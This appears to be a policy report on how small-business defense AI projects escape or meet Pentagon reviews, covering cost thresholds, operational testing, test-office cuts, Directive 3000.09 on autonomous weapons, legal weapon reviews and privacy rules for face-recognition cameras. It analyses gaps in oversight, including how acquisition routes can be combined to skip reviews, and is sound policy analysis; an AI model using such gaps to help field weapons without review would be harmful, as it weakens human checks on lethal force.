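In a tally of Phase III awards, a project can count as a transition before the forces have the technology. In September 2025 Pareto Frontier, a company with fewer than ten employees, won a $10.5 million Phase III contract from the Navy for software that protects military radio links from jamming. Its first Navy award dated from 2020. The new contract pays the company to develop the software further and work with the radios' manufacturers to install it. The Navy signed the contract before sailors or pilots had the improved radios.

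### From a contract to a working tool

None of these sources has a separate result for AI. The National Academies committee breaks its findings down by military service and type of company, and Howell and colleagues use the technology in each proposal mainly as a statistical control. The sources therefore don't show whether target recognition software reaches the forces more or less often than engine parts. That comparison would require identifying the AI projects, which the award records don't do reliably.

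Even a complete list of AI contracts would not show which software the forces use. The Army may buy a detection program and never install it, or install it on one drone in ten. Soldiers may switch it off because it gives too many false alarms. A large contractor may build a small company's software into a radar that thousands of people use every day, with no public record of the subcontract. The company measures would count some abandoned software as a success and miss some that is in daily use.

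Follow-on funding is an even poorer measure of how well the software works. An office might award a second research contract because the first version did well, or because it missed half the targets and needs fixing. In the spending records, a detector that mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a launcher looks the same as one that mistakes one in five thousand.

The National Academies committee recommends a public portal that would link each project's awards from Phase I to Phase III and show its readiness level and any later purchases. A member of Congress could use it to learn that the Air Force had bought a particular drone detector and that the detector had reached readiness level 9. The member would still need the test results to learn how often the detector mistakes an airliner for a threat.

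## Which reviews a major program gets, and when a small project meets them

A major weapons program has to produce much of the evidence that the records of small projects lack. At set points, people outside the program check its cost, its technology or its performance in a trial with typical users, and the program can't continue until the check is done. A small AI project gets these reviews only if the military expects to spend enough on it, or if its software becomes part of a larger weapon.

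### The thresholds

By law, a program is a major defense acquisition program if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or expects it to need more than $1 billion for research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion for procurement. Congress set these figures in December 2025, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a commercial reprint of the statute. HKA, a consulting firm, reports that the act also more than doubled the thresholds for a "major system", a lower category that helps determine which weapons need certain tests.

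| Category | Cost counted | Old threshold | Current threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major defense acquisition program | Research, development and testing | $300 million (1990 dollars) | $1 billion (2024 dollars) |
| Major defense acquisition program | Procurement | $1.8 billion (1990 dollars) | $4.5 billion (2024 dollars) |
| Major system | Research, development and testing | $115 million | $275 million |
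| Major system | Procurement | $540 million | $1.3 billion |

Consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1990 and 2024, so the old $300 million research threshold would be about $720 million in 2024 dollars, and the old $1.8 billion procurement threshold about $4.3 billion. By that measure, Congress raised the research threshold by nearly 40% in real terms and hardly changed the procurement threshold. The Secretary can also adjust both for defense inflation, according to Civic Source's *Authority to increase definitional threshold amounts*.

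Small business projects fall far below both figures. The research threshold is about 460 times the largest ordinary Phase II award. Even a $60 million Strategic Breakthrough project reaches only 6% of that threshold.

The cost test doesn't apply to an "automated information system", a term that usually means a business or data system rather than software inside a weapon. If Danti's question-answering tool counted as one, it wouldn't become a major program unless the Secretary designated it, however much the military spent on it.

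### What each review requires

Several of the reviews take place at milestones, the points where a senior official decides whether a major program may continue. Milestone A starts work to reduce technical risks, Milestone B starts full engineering development, and Milestone C starts production. Before Milestone B, the official must ensure that enough information exists to justify development and that the program makes appropriate trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance. These rules are federal law, set out in the U.S. Code.

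In December 2024, Congress softened the requirement for a certification before Milestone B, and the U.S. Code now lists "factors to be considered" instead. Auditors can hold an official to a signed certification, but it is much harder to prove that an official failed to consider a factor.

Another section of the U.S. Code also bars the official from approving full development or production without an independent cost estimate. The estimate must explain what could push the cost up, and Congress receives that explanation in the Selected Acquisition Report, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. If a major program exceeds its budget by a wide margin, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and then cancel, restructure or recertify the program. POGO, a watchdog group, considers the act poorly enforced.

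The Pentagon also requires technology readiness assessments for its major programs. The cost reports give Congress a regular chance to ask questions, but neither they nor the assessments measure accuracy.

Operational testing is the review most likely to reveal a flaw such as a ship tracker confusing fishing boats with patrol boats. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code requires it for major programs that buy a weapon classed as a major system, and for every element of the ballistic missile defense system, regardless of cost. These programs and elements cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until typical users have completed the initial tests.

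The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs an independent office in the Pentagon, must approve the test plans in writing. After the tests, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees can't help run the tests unless they would also support the weapon in combat.

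An assessment based entirely on computer simulation or program documents doesn't count as an operational test. A company that had evaluated its software only in simulation, as the Air Force's 2025 vehicle-tracking topic allows at first, would still face an operational test. The Pentagon can start using a weapon before the director has reported, but the report must then follow as soon as practicable.

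In live-fire testing, testers fire realistic munitions at a vehicle loaded for combat to learn how well it protects its crew, and fire new munitions at realistic targets to learn how much they destroy. The requirement covers major systems with features that protect their users, so it normally excludes drones without a crew. It also covers conventional munitions that are major systems, and munitions that the military plans to buy in quantities above one million rounds.

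The live-fire section of the U.S. Code sets no minimum cost or quantity for missiles, so even a cheap interceptor such as the Coyote could need a lethality test. That test would show what happens when the interceptor reaches its target, but not whether the software chose the right target. The Secretary of Defense can waive live-fire tests that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the President can suspend the requirement in wartime.

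### How far the reviews reach

The table applies these triggers to four stages of a small business project. The Secretary could change the answer in any row by designating the program as major.

| Review | Phase I study | Phase II prototype | Large Phase III purchase | Component or software update for an existing weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone decisions | No | No | Only if it is a major program or part of one | Only if the weapon is a major program with a milestone still ahead |
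| Independent cost estimate | No | No | Only if it is a major program or part of one | As part of the weapon's estimate, if development or production has yet to begin |
| Technology readiness assessment | No | Not required | Only if it is a major program or part of one | If it is a key technology in a major program that still faces an assessment |
| Cost reports to Congress | No | No | Only if it is a major program or part of one | As part of the weapon's total cost |
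| Independent operational test | No | No | Major programs that buy major weapon systems, and elements of missile defense | Yes, if it arrives before the weapon's initial test; no automatic trigger afterwards |
| Live-fire test | No | No | Missiles, major munitions, and major systems that protect a crew | If the Secretary finds that it would significantly change a covered weapon's survivability or lethality |

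As the last column shows, only the live-fire law has a clause for upgrades, so a better warhead for an existing missile can trigger new tests. It is odd that the operational-testing law has none, because an update to recognition software could change what a weapon fires at far more than a new warhead would.

A purchase below the thresholds can still get an operational test. Under the statute, each service's own test organization decides how many copies of a smaller system it needs for testing. But the law doesn't require test results before a smaller system goes into production.

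### What the recent reforms changed

The fiscal 2026 act raised the thresholds as part of a larger overhaul meant mainly to speed up acquisition. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* argues that new equipment can take more than a decade to arrive, by which time the threat has changed and the technology is outdated.

The act turns program executive officers, who each supervised a group of programs, into portfolio acquisition executives with a broader role. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes this as a move from overseeing individual programs to managing a whole portfolio. An executive responsible for all counter-drone equipment might notice that several bases are buying the same detector. But a weak product may be easier to overlook in a large portfolio than in a program with its own reviews.

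The start of the process has also changed. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the council of senior officers that reviews requirements must now look for useful advances in technology, including commercial ones, and consider input from users and industry. This makes the start of a large weapons program a little more like an SBIR open topic.

Congress also created an office to rapidly buy products that are not programs of record. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* describes such products as technology that has not been through years of rigorous testing. Many small companies' products would fit that description.

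Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that parts of the act take effect only after officials write new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 could restore some oversight. POGO made three proposals for strengthening the Nunn-McCurdy Act: shorter deadlines, the inclusion of upkeep costs, and a vote by Congress after a second serious overrun. It reports that the House version adopts two of them. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July 2026. A motion in the Senate to take up its own version failed, and in mid-September the two chambers were still preparing to negotiate a final text.

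### The smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected that this would save $300 million a year. By September the office was back up to 45 posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

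The list of programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even so, there are now nearly four programs per civilian post, compared with about two before. This is only a rough measure of workload because the count of posts includes administrative staff and leaves out military officers.

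GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. Staff told auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in areas they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of one support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. GAO identified a risk but reported no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

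Military Times reports that the office eliminated a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It is one of the less noticed changes, but it may matter most for AI. Someone else may have taken over the directorate's work on machine learning, but the remaining staff are already stretched.

Congress has resisted the cuts by requiring the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2026 act, to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. But Senator Warren's office, which opposes the cuts, wrote to Hegseth (2026) that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify them, and that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports gave the public a rare independent account of how weapons performed. The 2024 edition ran to 498 pages, according to CBS News.

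The effect on small projects comes mostly later, when their software goes into a larger weapon and the office has less time and expertise to examine it. They lose little directly, because few would have been on the list.

### Four ways to miss a review

The claim that SBIR and STTR projects escape review can mean that the law exempts them, that they cost too little to require it, that they are reviewed only when a larger program absorbs them, or that nobody adds up many small purchases.

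The legal definition of a major program excludes highly sensitive classified programs, business systems, and programs on the two fast routes described below, but it doesn't exclude small business projects. If the Navy signed a $5 billion Phase III contract for a new interceptor, the interceptor would still need cost estimates and operational tests, even though it began as a feasibility study.

Low cost explains nearly all of the missing reviews. Darkhive's $49.7 million production award is about 1% of the procurement threshold for a major program and less than 4% of the threshold for a major system. The $15 million ceiling on EpiSci's 2024 contract is 1.5% of the research threshold for a major program. A large contractor's $50 million project also falls below the thresholds, so the missing reviews have more to do with project size than with the grant programs.

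Cost is a poor guide to the importance of software, though a reasonable one for an aircraft carrier. A company might build a target recognition program for $2 million, and the Air Force could copy it to a hundred aircraft for little more than the cost of installation. The program could then influence more decisions to fire than a weapon that cost a thousand times as much. The missile defense rule shows that Congress can require a test because of what a system does, whatever its price.

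Joining a larger program often delays a small project's review but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the Air Force adds a small company's recognition software to a new aircraft before the aircraft's initial operational test. Crews use the software during the test, and the director's report covers it, as it would cover SBIR work in an aircraft such as the FQ-44A. But the report is on the whole aircraft, so the aircraft might still pass if the software misidentifies one vehicle in thirty, especially if the test range has few civilian vehicles.

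Software for a weapon already in service is easier to field. The Air Force's search-and-track topic is for the AC-130J gunship, which crews already fly, so the new software can reach them without a production decision. Air Force testers may well try it first, and the test office can oversee later trials of any weapon on its list. But under the operational-testing law, installation doesn't have to wait for either group.

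The evidence is weak for the last version of the claim, that many small purchases add up to a major program nobody reviews. The law counts all the planned stages of a single program, so a service can't avoid the procurement threshold by buying in batches. It doesn't combine separate programs, but their totals would rarely reach the threshold if it did. Even the Army's ten counter-drone contracts of September 2026, with combined ceilings of $4.15 billion, would fall $350 million short if the Army treated them as one program.

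A better reason to add up purchases is that the same mistake could appear in many places. If forty bases each buy the same company's drone detector for $2 million, the total is only $80 million, but all forty will miss the same drones. No review in the table is designed to find a mistake repeated across bases.

### Whether the grant route is special

The Pentagon has other ways to buy quickly, and programs that use two of them don't count as major programs, whatever they cost. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes and purchases that a service expects to complete within about five years. The software pathway is for programs that deliver software in frequent updates. In PolicyRisk's text of the law, the exclusion for this pathway also covers some associated hardware.

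Prototype agreements work more like SBIR. They are a type of "other transaction", the flexible contract the Navy offered in its counter-drone topic. If companies competed for the original agreement and the prototype succeeds, the military can usually move to production without another competition. This type of contract doesn't change the definition of a major program.

| Route | Reviews for major programs | Competition before production |
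|---|---|---|
| SBIR or STTR Phase III | Apply above the thresholds | Earlier award counts as the competition |
| Prototype agreement | Apply above the thresholds | Original competition can cover production |
| Middle tier | Excluded at any cost | Depends on the contract |
| Software pathway | Excluded at any cost | Depends on the contract |

The rules require more review for a very large SBIR purchase than for a middle-tier program of the same size. The test office can choose to oversee middle-tier programs, and in fiscal 2024 Congress gave it $10.6 million to expand that oversight. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs.

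Staff at the office told GAO that the services could be using the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this as a concern rather than a finding, and the staff have a professional interest in a wider role. Still, GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and other smaller programs.

The routes can also be combined to skip more checks than any one of them would alone. A company with an old SBIR award could win a Phase III contract to supply recognition software for a program on the software pathway. The military could then skip both a new competition and all the reviews for major programs.

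Even the Phase III exemption from competition is less unusual than it was. To skip competition on an ordinary contract, the Pentagon needs a justification approved by an official whose rank depends on the contract's value. According to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*, a purchasing organization's competition advocate can now approve contracts of up to $100 million, up from $10 million. A Phase III contract still needs less paperwork, but large sole-source contracts have become easier to sign without an SBIR award.

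### How much review a small project needs

One argument for lighter review is that a full review would be out of proportion to a small project. The law requires a program to pay for its mandatory tests out of its own funds. A realistic trial needs troops, aircraft, a range and targets, and could easily cost more than the $2 million prototype being tested. Most feasibility studies never lead to a weapon, so fully reviewing each one would protect almost nobody.

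Delay can also be dangerous, because a base that has no drone detector while its paperwork is incomplete may be worse off than one with a mediocre detector. Hegseth made this case in November 2025 when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Many in Congress also want faster acquisition, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes lawmakers' worry that the Pentagon has been too slow to use the flexible powers it already has.

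This argument is strong for studies and for prototypes that stay with their developers. It is weaker once troops rely on the product, because the stakes then depend on how they use it, and the dollar thresholds do not reflect that change.

Testing can also happen throughout a program instead of in one slow examination at the end. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help plan purchases from the start, test in repeated rounds and get continuous feedback from users, after finding these practices largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for major and middle-tier programs. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but according to Senator Warren's office, it had not acted on any of them by August 2026. For a small AI project, following this advice might only mean sending a tester to the Phase II demonstration with images the company has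 never seen.

The history of the test office shows why risk shouldn't be judged by price. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned when soldiers used it in Vietnam. One rifle costs very little, but the harm came from issuing the same faulty design to so many people. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the programs dropped from the office's list in 2025 included the Army's new rifle.

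## Rules that apply whatever the size of the project

Some rules depend on what a system does, so they can apply even to a $2 million prototype that avoids nearly every review based on cost. The main one for AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy that covers a startup's interceptor on the same terms as a large contractor's missile. Military lawyers must also review new weapons, whatever the price. Software that advises an officer, or a camera that recognizes faces, can fall outside both rules.

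### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012, classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon picks and attacks its own targets once activated. It counts as "operator-supervised" if a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, but its software may still find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the munition.

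The directive bans none of these weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that Pentagon policy never required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase either. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define that standard. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

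The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, and anything else that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't cover an unarmed surveillance drone, even one that flies autonomously.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw in practice. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software is choosing targets in a weapon that the Pentagon treats as semi-autonomous.

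Classification also depends on how the military uses a weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly complete a mission by itself, but in the field an operator has made the final decision on each attack. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A company could deliver software capable of full autonomy with that feature switched off, and the need for review would depend on what officials say they intend.

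### The two senior reviews and the waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

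At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator. The design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The service also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, the officials look for evidence that the service has tested the weapon realistically, trained its operators, set up a way to monitor it in use, completed the legal review, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

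These are demanding questions, and some of them are missing from the grant programs' own conditions. But a small company may not face them for years, until formal development starts. That happens at Milestone B for major programs and, for everything else, after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation and risk reduction phase. A Phase I study, and probably most Phase II work, comes before that point. Small projects often have no milestone or review by those names, so somebody has to judge when formal development has started.

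"Fielding" means operational use, however the system was bought, so prototypes aren't exempt. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count. Troops can therefore try an autonomous prototype in an exercise before either approval, if the project hasn't yet reached formal development. This is reasonable because the second review depends on evidence from realistic trials.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no numerical threshold for such changes. If a unit retrains an approved drone's recognition model on a new type of vehicle, the service that owns the drone has to decide whether the change is substantial. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise, but only when a service asks.

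The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't define urgency. The waiver clause covers only the senior reviews. The duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

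The Pentagon has published no count of reviews, approvals or waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who refused to discuss the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official statement that it had not. A low number of reviews could mean that few such weapons exist, or that the military services treat most of their projects as exempt.

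Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### The exemption for defense against fast or mass attacks

Interceptors are the autonomous weapons most likely to be exempt from senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) to stop an attack too fast or too large for ordinary control. The weapon must be defending an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. A separate exemption covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

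If 30 drones reach a base within one minute, a lone supervisor has two seconds for each. Nobody can study a camera image and approve a shot at that pace, and waiting for approval could get people killed. For decades, navies have accepted automatic guns as a last defense against missiles for the same reason.

The same arithmetic weakens the safeguard, though, because the supervisor must be able to stop a mistaken engagement and two seconds is hardly enough to notice one. Supervision works better if the software marks only doubtful cases, such as a slow object on a civilian flight path. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, but sets no minimum time for a person to react.

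The exemption's limits matter for a small company's product. An infantry platoon on foot is neither an installation nor a platform, so an autonomous interceptor that protects it seems to need senior review. A light aircraft is equipment with people inside, and the directive doesn't explain whether it counts as a materiel target. Capturing a drone with a net is non-lethal but still kinetic, so it doesn't qualify for the separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons such as jammers.

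Because the exemptions depend on use, the same interceptor can be exempt when it defends an airbase and subject to review when a unit sends it to hunt drone crews behind enemy lines. Commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption without approval. The directive also calls for acquisition rules that require officials to document each exemption before formal development and again before fielding. This gives the Pentagon a record of each decision, but nobody outside the project has to agree with it.

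Pressure to move faster is strongest in counter-drone defense. In autumn 2026, Hegseth issued a memo to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth then issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It is unclear whether either version changes how Directive 3000.09 applies. Most base defenses may not need a change, since they can already use the exemption.

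### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

No revised text seems to have been public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or circulated a draft internally. There is also no public sign that it has suspended the directive as a whole.

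The memorandum calls for an update that keeps pace with AI, respects the chain of command and fits the administration's wider policy, but it doesn't direct the Pentagon to drop the senior reviews. The wider policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable, so a drafter could use it to defend either a shorter review or a stricter one.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would write the directive's existing review process into law. The draft describes human judgment more concretely than the directive does. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets.

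The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could especially help small projects, because a base that bought one company's drone detector might learn of another base's problems with it. Testing duties would go to the operational test office, although the Pentagon's budget request for that office fell by two-thirds. The provisions were still a proposal in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include such rules in the final bill.

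### The legal review of a new weapon

Since the 1970s, Pentagon policy has required lawyers to check that each new weapon is lawful. Many other countries do the same under Article 36 of a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined that treaty. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's design would cause needless suffering, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and whether any specific law prohibits it.

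For AI, the hard legal question is usually discrimination. A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Whether a recognition program makes that impossible depends on its error rate and where troops will use it. A drone that confuses tractors with armored vehicles may be lawful over open sea but unlawful over farmland. A lawyer who receives only a product description and an average accuracy figure can't judge whether the planned use is lawful.

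The directive makes the heads of the military services and defense agencies responsible for arranging legal reviews. In practice, the office that plans to buy or field the weapon requests the review, and the company supplies the technical details. The company can't order a review of its own product, but it can ask its technical point of contact to involve the lawyers early, which costs much less than redesigning a finished weapon. In an open topic with no military user, there may be no office with a reason to request a review.

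The timing of the legal review depends on the type of weapon. Weapons that need senior review get a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. For other weapons, including exempt interceptors and semi-autonomous weapons, the directive requires a review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification". A Phase II contract pays for research and a prototype, so the requirement arguably doesn't apply until a military service intends to buy the weapon. By then the company may have spent two years and $2 million on a design that hasn't had a legal review.

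Because this rule includes the word "modification", it covers some cases that operational testing does not. New recognition software that changes how a gunship already in service selects or engages targets looks like a modification that lawyers should review. Here too, the review depends on somebody noticing that a software update counts as a modification.

### Principles, barriers and reports to Congress

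The Pentagon's AI ethical principles of February 2020 apply more broadly than the weapons rules because they cover all of its AI. People must remain responsible for the systems, try to minimize unintended bias, and be able to trace how a system was built. Each system needs a well-defined use, testing throughout its life, and a way for people to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

The principles are sensible aims, but they contain no error limits that a company could fail to meet, and they name no official who must approve a small project. The directive assigns officials to turn them into concrete, testable requirements, and progress has been uneven. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO audit of AI projects that included target recognition. Officials told the auditors that projects didn't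 always closely follow the guidelines.

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had left nearly half of its responsible AI plan unfinished and that its AI oversight office was 70% understaffed. The outlet is obscure and its account is second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy counts testing, certification and data-sharing rules among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and sets up a board that can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles are department policy rather than statute, so the board could in theory waive them too. No public record shows that it has done so.

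The Arms Control Association reports that the strategy also requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. The June memorandum goes further, directing agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. A small company that builds on a commercial model therefore can't count on the model's supplier to prevent misuse.

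Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders have the authority to stop using a bad tool, but a commander who already depends on a product isn't a neutral judge of it.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act adds notice of waivers. These reports and notices could give lawmakers the count that the public lacks. They won't reveal much about exempt interceptors, which need neither an approval nor a waiver, or about software that isn't a weapon.

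### Three products under the rules

Suppose three small companies each have a Phase II award of about $2 million. The first builds an interceptor drone that picks its own targets, the second writes software that ranks targets for an officer, and the third links cameras to a program that recognizes faces. The table lists two versions of the interceptor because the rules that apply depend on how it is supervised and used.

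| Check | Interceptor, supervised, defends a base | Interceptor, unsupervised, hunts alone | Target-ranking software | Face-recognition cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review | No, but officials must document the exemption | Before formal development and before fielding | No, while an officer selects each target | No |
| Legal review as a weapon | Before purchase | Preliminary and final | Only if it is part of a weapon system | No |
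| AI ethical principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy and intelligence rules | Seldom relevant | Seldom relevant | Apply to some of its data | Main source of limits |
| Outside check likely during Phase II | Range safety | Range safety | None | Human-subjects review, if the company films volunteers |

#### The interceptor

During Phase II, the company flies its drone against target drones at a test range. The directive's general design duties already apply, so the controls must let an operator see what the drone is doing and shut it off. No senior official has to check this yet. Range officers will check that the drone can't leave the test area, but that check doesn't show whether it can tell a quadcopter from a bird.

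Suppose an airbase then wants to buy 50 of the drones through Phase III. If an operator supervises them and they attack only other drones in defense of the base, the program office documents the exemption and asks for a legal review. The base can then field them once it has met the general testing and training rules, possibly without the three senior officials ever seeing the project.

If an Army unit wanted the same drone to patrol beyond its lines and attack any drone launchers it found, without a radio link, no one would be supervising the drone and the mission would no longer be local defense. The weapon would therefore need senior review, even if the Army bought only ten. If the first review came after the drone was built, the officials would be approving a finished design instead of shaping it. If a war made the need urgent, those officials could also ask for a waiver.

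#### The software that ranks targets

The ranking software uses drone video and radio signals to list 200 vehicles in order of importance, and an officer picks which ones to strike. If the software is built into an armed aircraft's controls, it is probably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The directive then requires testing, clear displays and a legal review, but not senior approval.

If the same software runs on a laptop in a headquarters, it may not be part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with the related equipment, people and services they need to work. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is "related equipment", but an office that wants to move quickly has an incentive to call it a planning tool. If it is treated as one, neither Directive 3000.09 nor the weapons review applies.

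*Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong because the software's ranking of possible targets determines what the officer looks at first, and a vehicle at the bottom of the list may never get attention. The main objection is that maps, weather forecasts and email also influence strikes, and a rule that covered them all would be useless. A narrower rule could cover only software that identifies or ranks specific people or objects for attack.

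Speed is the other difficulty. An officer who receives 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, but an officer who receives 1,200 has 24 seconds. Formally, the officer still selects every target, and no rule in the directive takes effect when the pace increases tenfold. Critics raised this danger at a hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

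The law of war still binds the officer, who must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. That duty applies to each strike and doesn't settle whether the software is good enough to use. If an engineer later connects the list to a drone that attacks the top entry automatically, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. The small company may not know, since another contractor could make the connection.

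#### The cameras that recognize faces

A camera network carries no weapon, so Directive 3000.09 and the legal review of weapons do not apply to it. The limits on its use depend mostly on who runs it and whom it watches.

A project's first check can come when the company plans to film volunteers to train or test its program. This may count as research on human subjects, which an ethics board and a Pentagon office must approve before it starts. Their review covers the volunteers' consent and data, but not the people the finished product will watch.

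If a security office puts the cameras at the gate of a base in the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 probably applies. It covers records on American citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing the database before using it, although it can claim exemptions for law enforcement and classified material. It usually also has to complete a privacy impact assessment, unless the network is a national security system.

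A separate Pentagon directive, 5200.27, restricts what ordinary military units may collect on people with no connection to the department. Units may collect information to protect bases and staff, but generally must destroy it within 90 days unless a rule authorizes them to keep it. Companies have to design for this limit, because a network that stores every face forever would be hard to use lawfully at the gate. The Posse Comitatus Act also limits the use of troops to enforce civilian law, which matters if the base wants to track people through the neighboring town.

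An intelligence unit follows different rules, set by Executive Order 12333 and a Pentagon manual that implements it. The unit needs an authorized intelligence purpose to collect information on Americans, and must then decide within a set period, usually five years, whether it may keep the information permanently. Foreigners outside the United States get far less protection, so the same cameras could run with few privacy limits in an overseas city.

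These rules cover how data is collected, stored and shared, but hardly address accuracy. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras each day and the program wrongly matches one in a thousand to a watch list. Guards would stop 20 innocent people a day, and the network could still comply with every privacy rule above.

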